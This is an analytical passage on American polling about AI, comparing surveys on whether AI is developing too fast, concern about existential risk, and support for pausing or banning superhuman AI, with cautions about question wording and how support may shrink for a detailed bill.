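Americans are worried about AI, and more of them want it to slow down than speed up. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults chose "too fast", including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent chose "too slowly". In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If both polls are accurate, at least 37 percent of adults hold both views.

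Neither question is about what the government should do. Someone worried about jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork may think AI is moving too fast and have no opinion about superintelligence. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider quite unlikely.

The Future of Life Institute, which was then campaigning for a prohibition, came closer to asking about a ban in a poll it published in October 2025. Sixty-four percent of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent supported continuing the fast development already under way. But the 64 percent includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe, so it does not show how many would support Sanders's permanent ban.

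Small changes in wording can shift poll results without reversing them. After the 2023 open letter, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov, which worded the question differently, found 58 to 61 percent in favour and 19 to 23 percent against. Support therefore exceeded opposition by between 26 and about 40 points. Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found a similar consistency.

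Support for a general idea tends to shrink when a bill adds the details. Sanders's bill includes a new government department, long prison sentences and a halt to most frontier development, and someone who wants slower AI could object to any of these. Opponents would also tell voters that China might take the lead. A poll that described the bill and gave both sides' best arguments would be much better evidence of support for it than a poll asking whether people worry about AI.

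Even strong public support may not change a law if few people vote on the issue. AI may be starting to matter more to voters in the United States, where possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans in September. A treaty would also need support in other countries, and opinion varies widely by region. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited.
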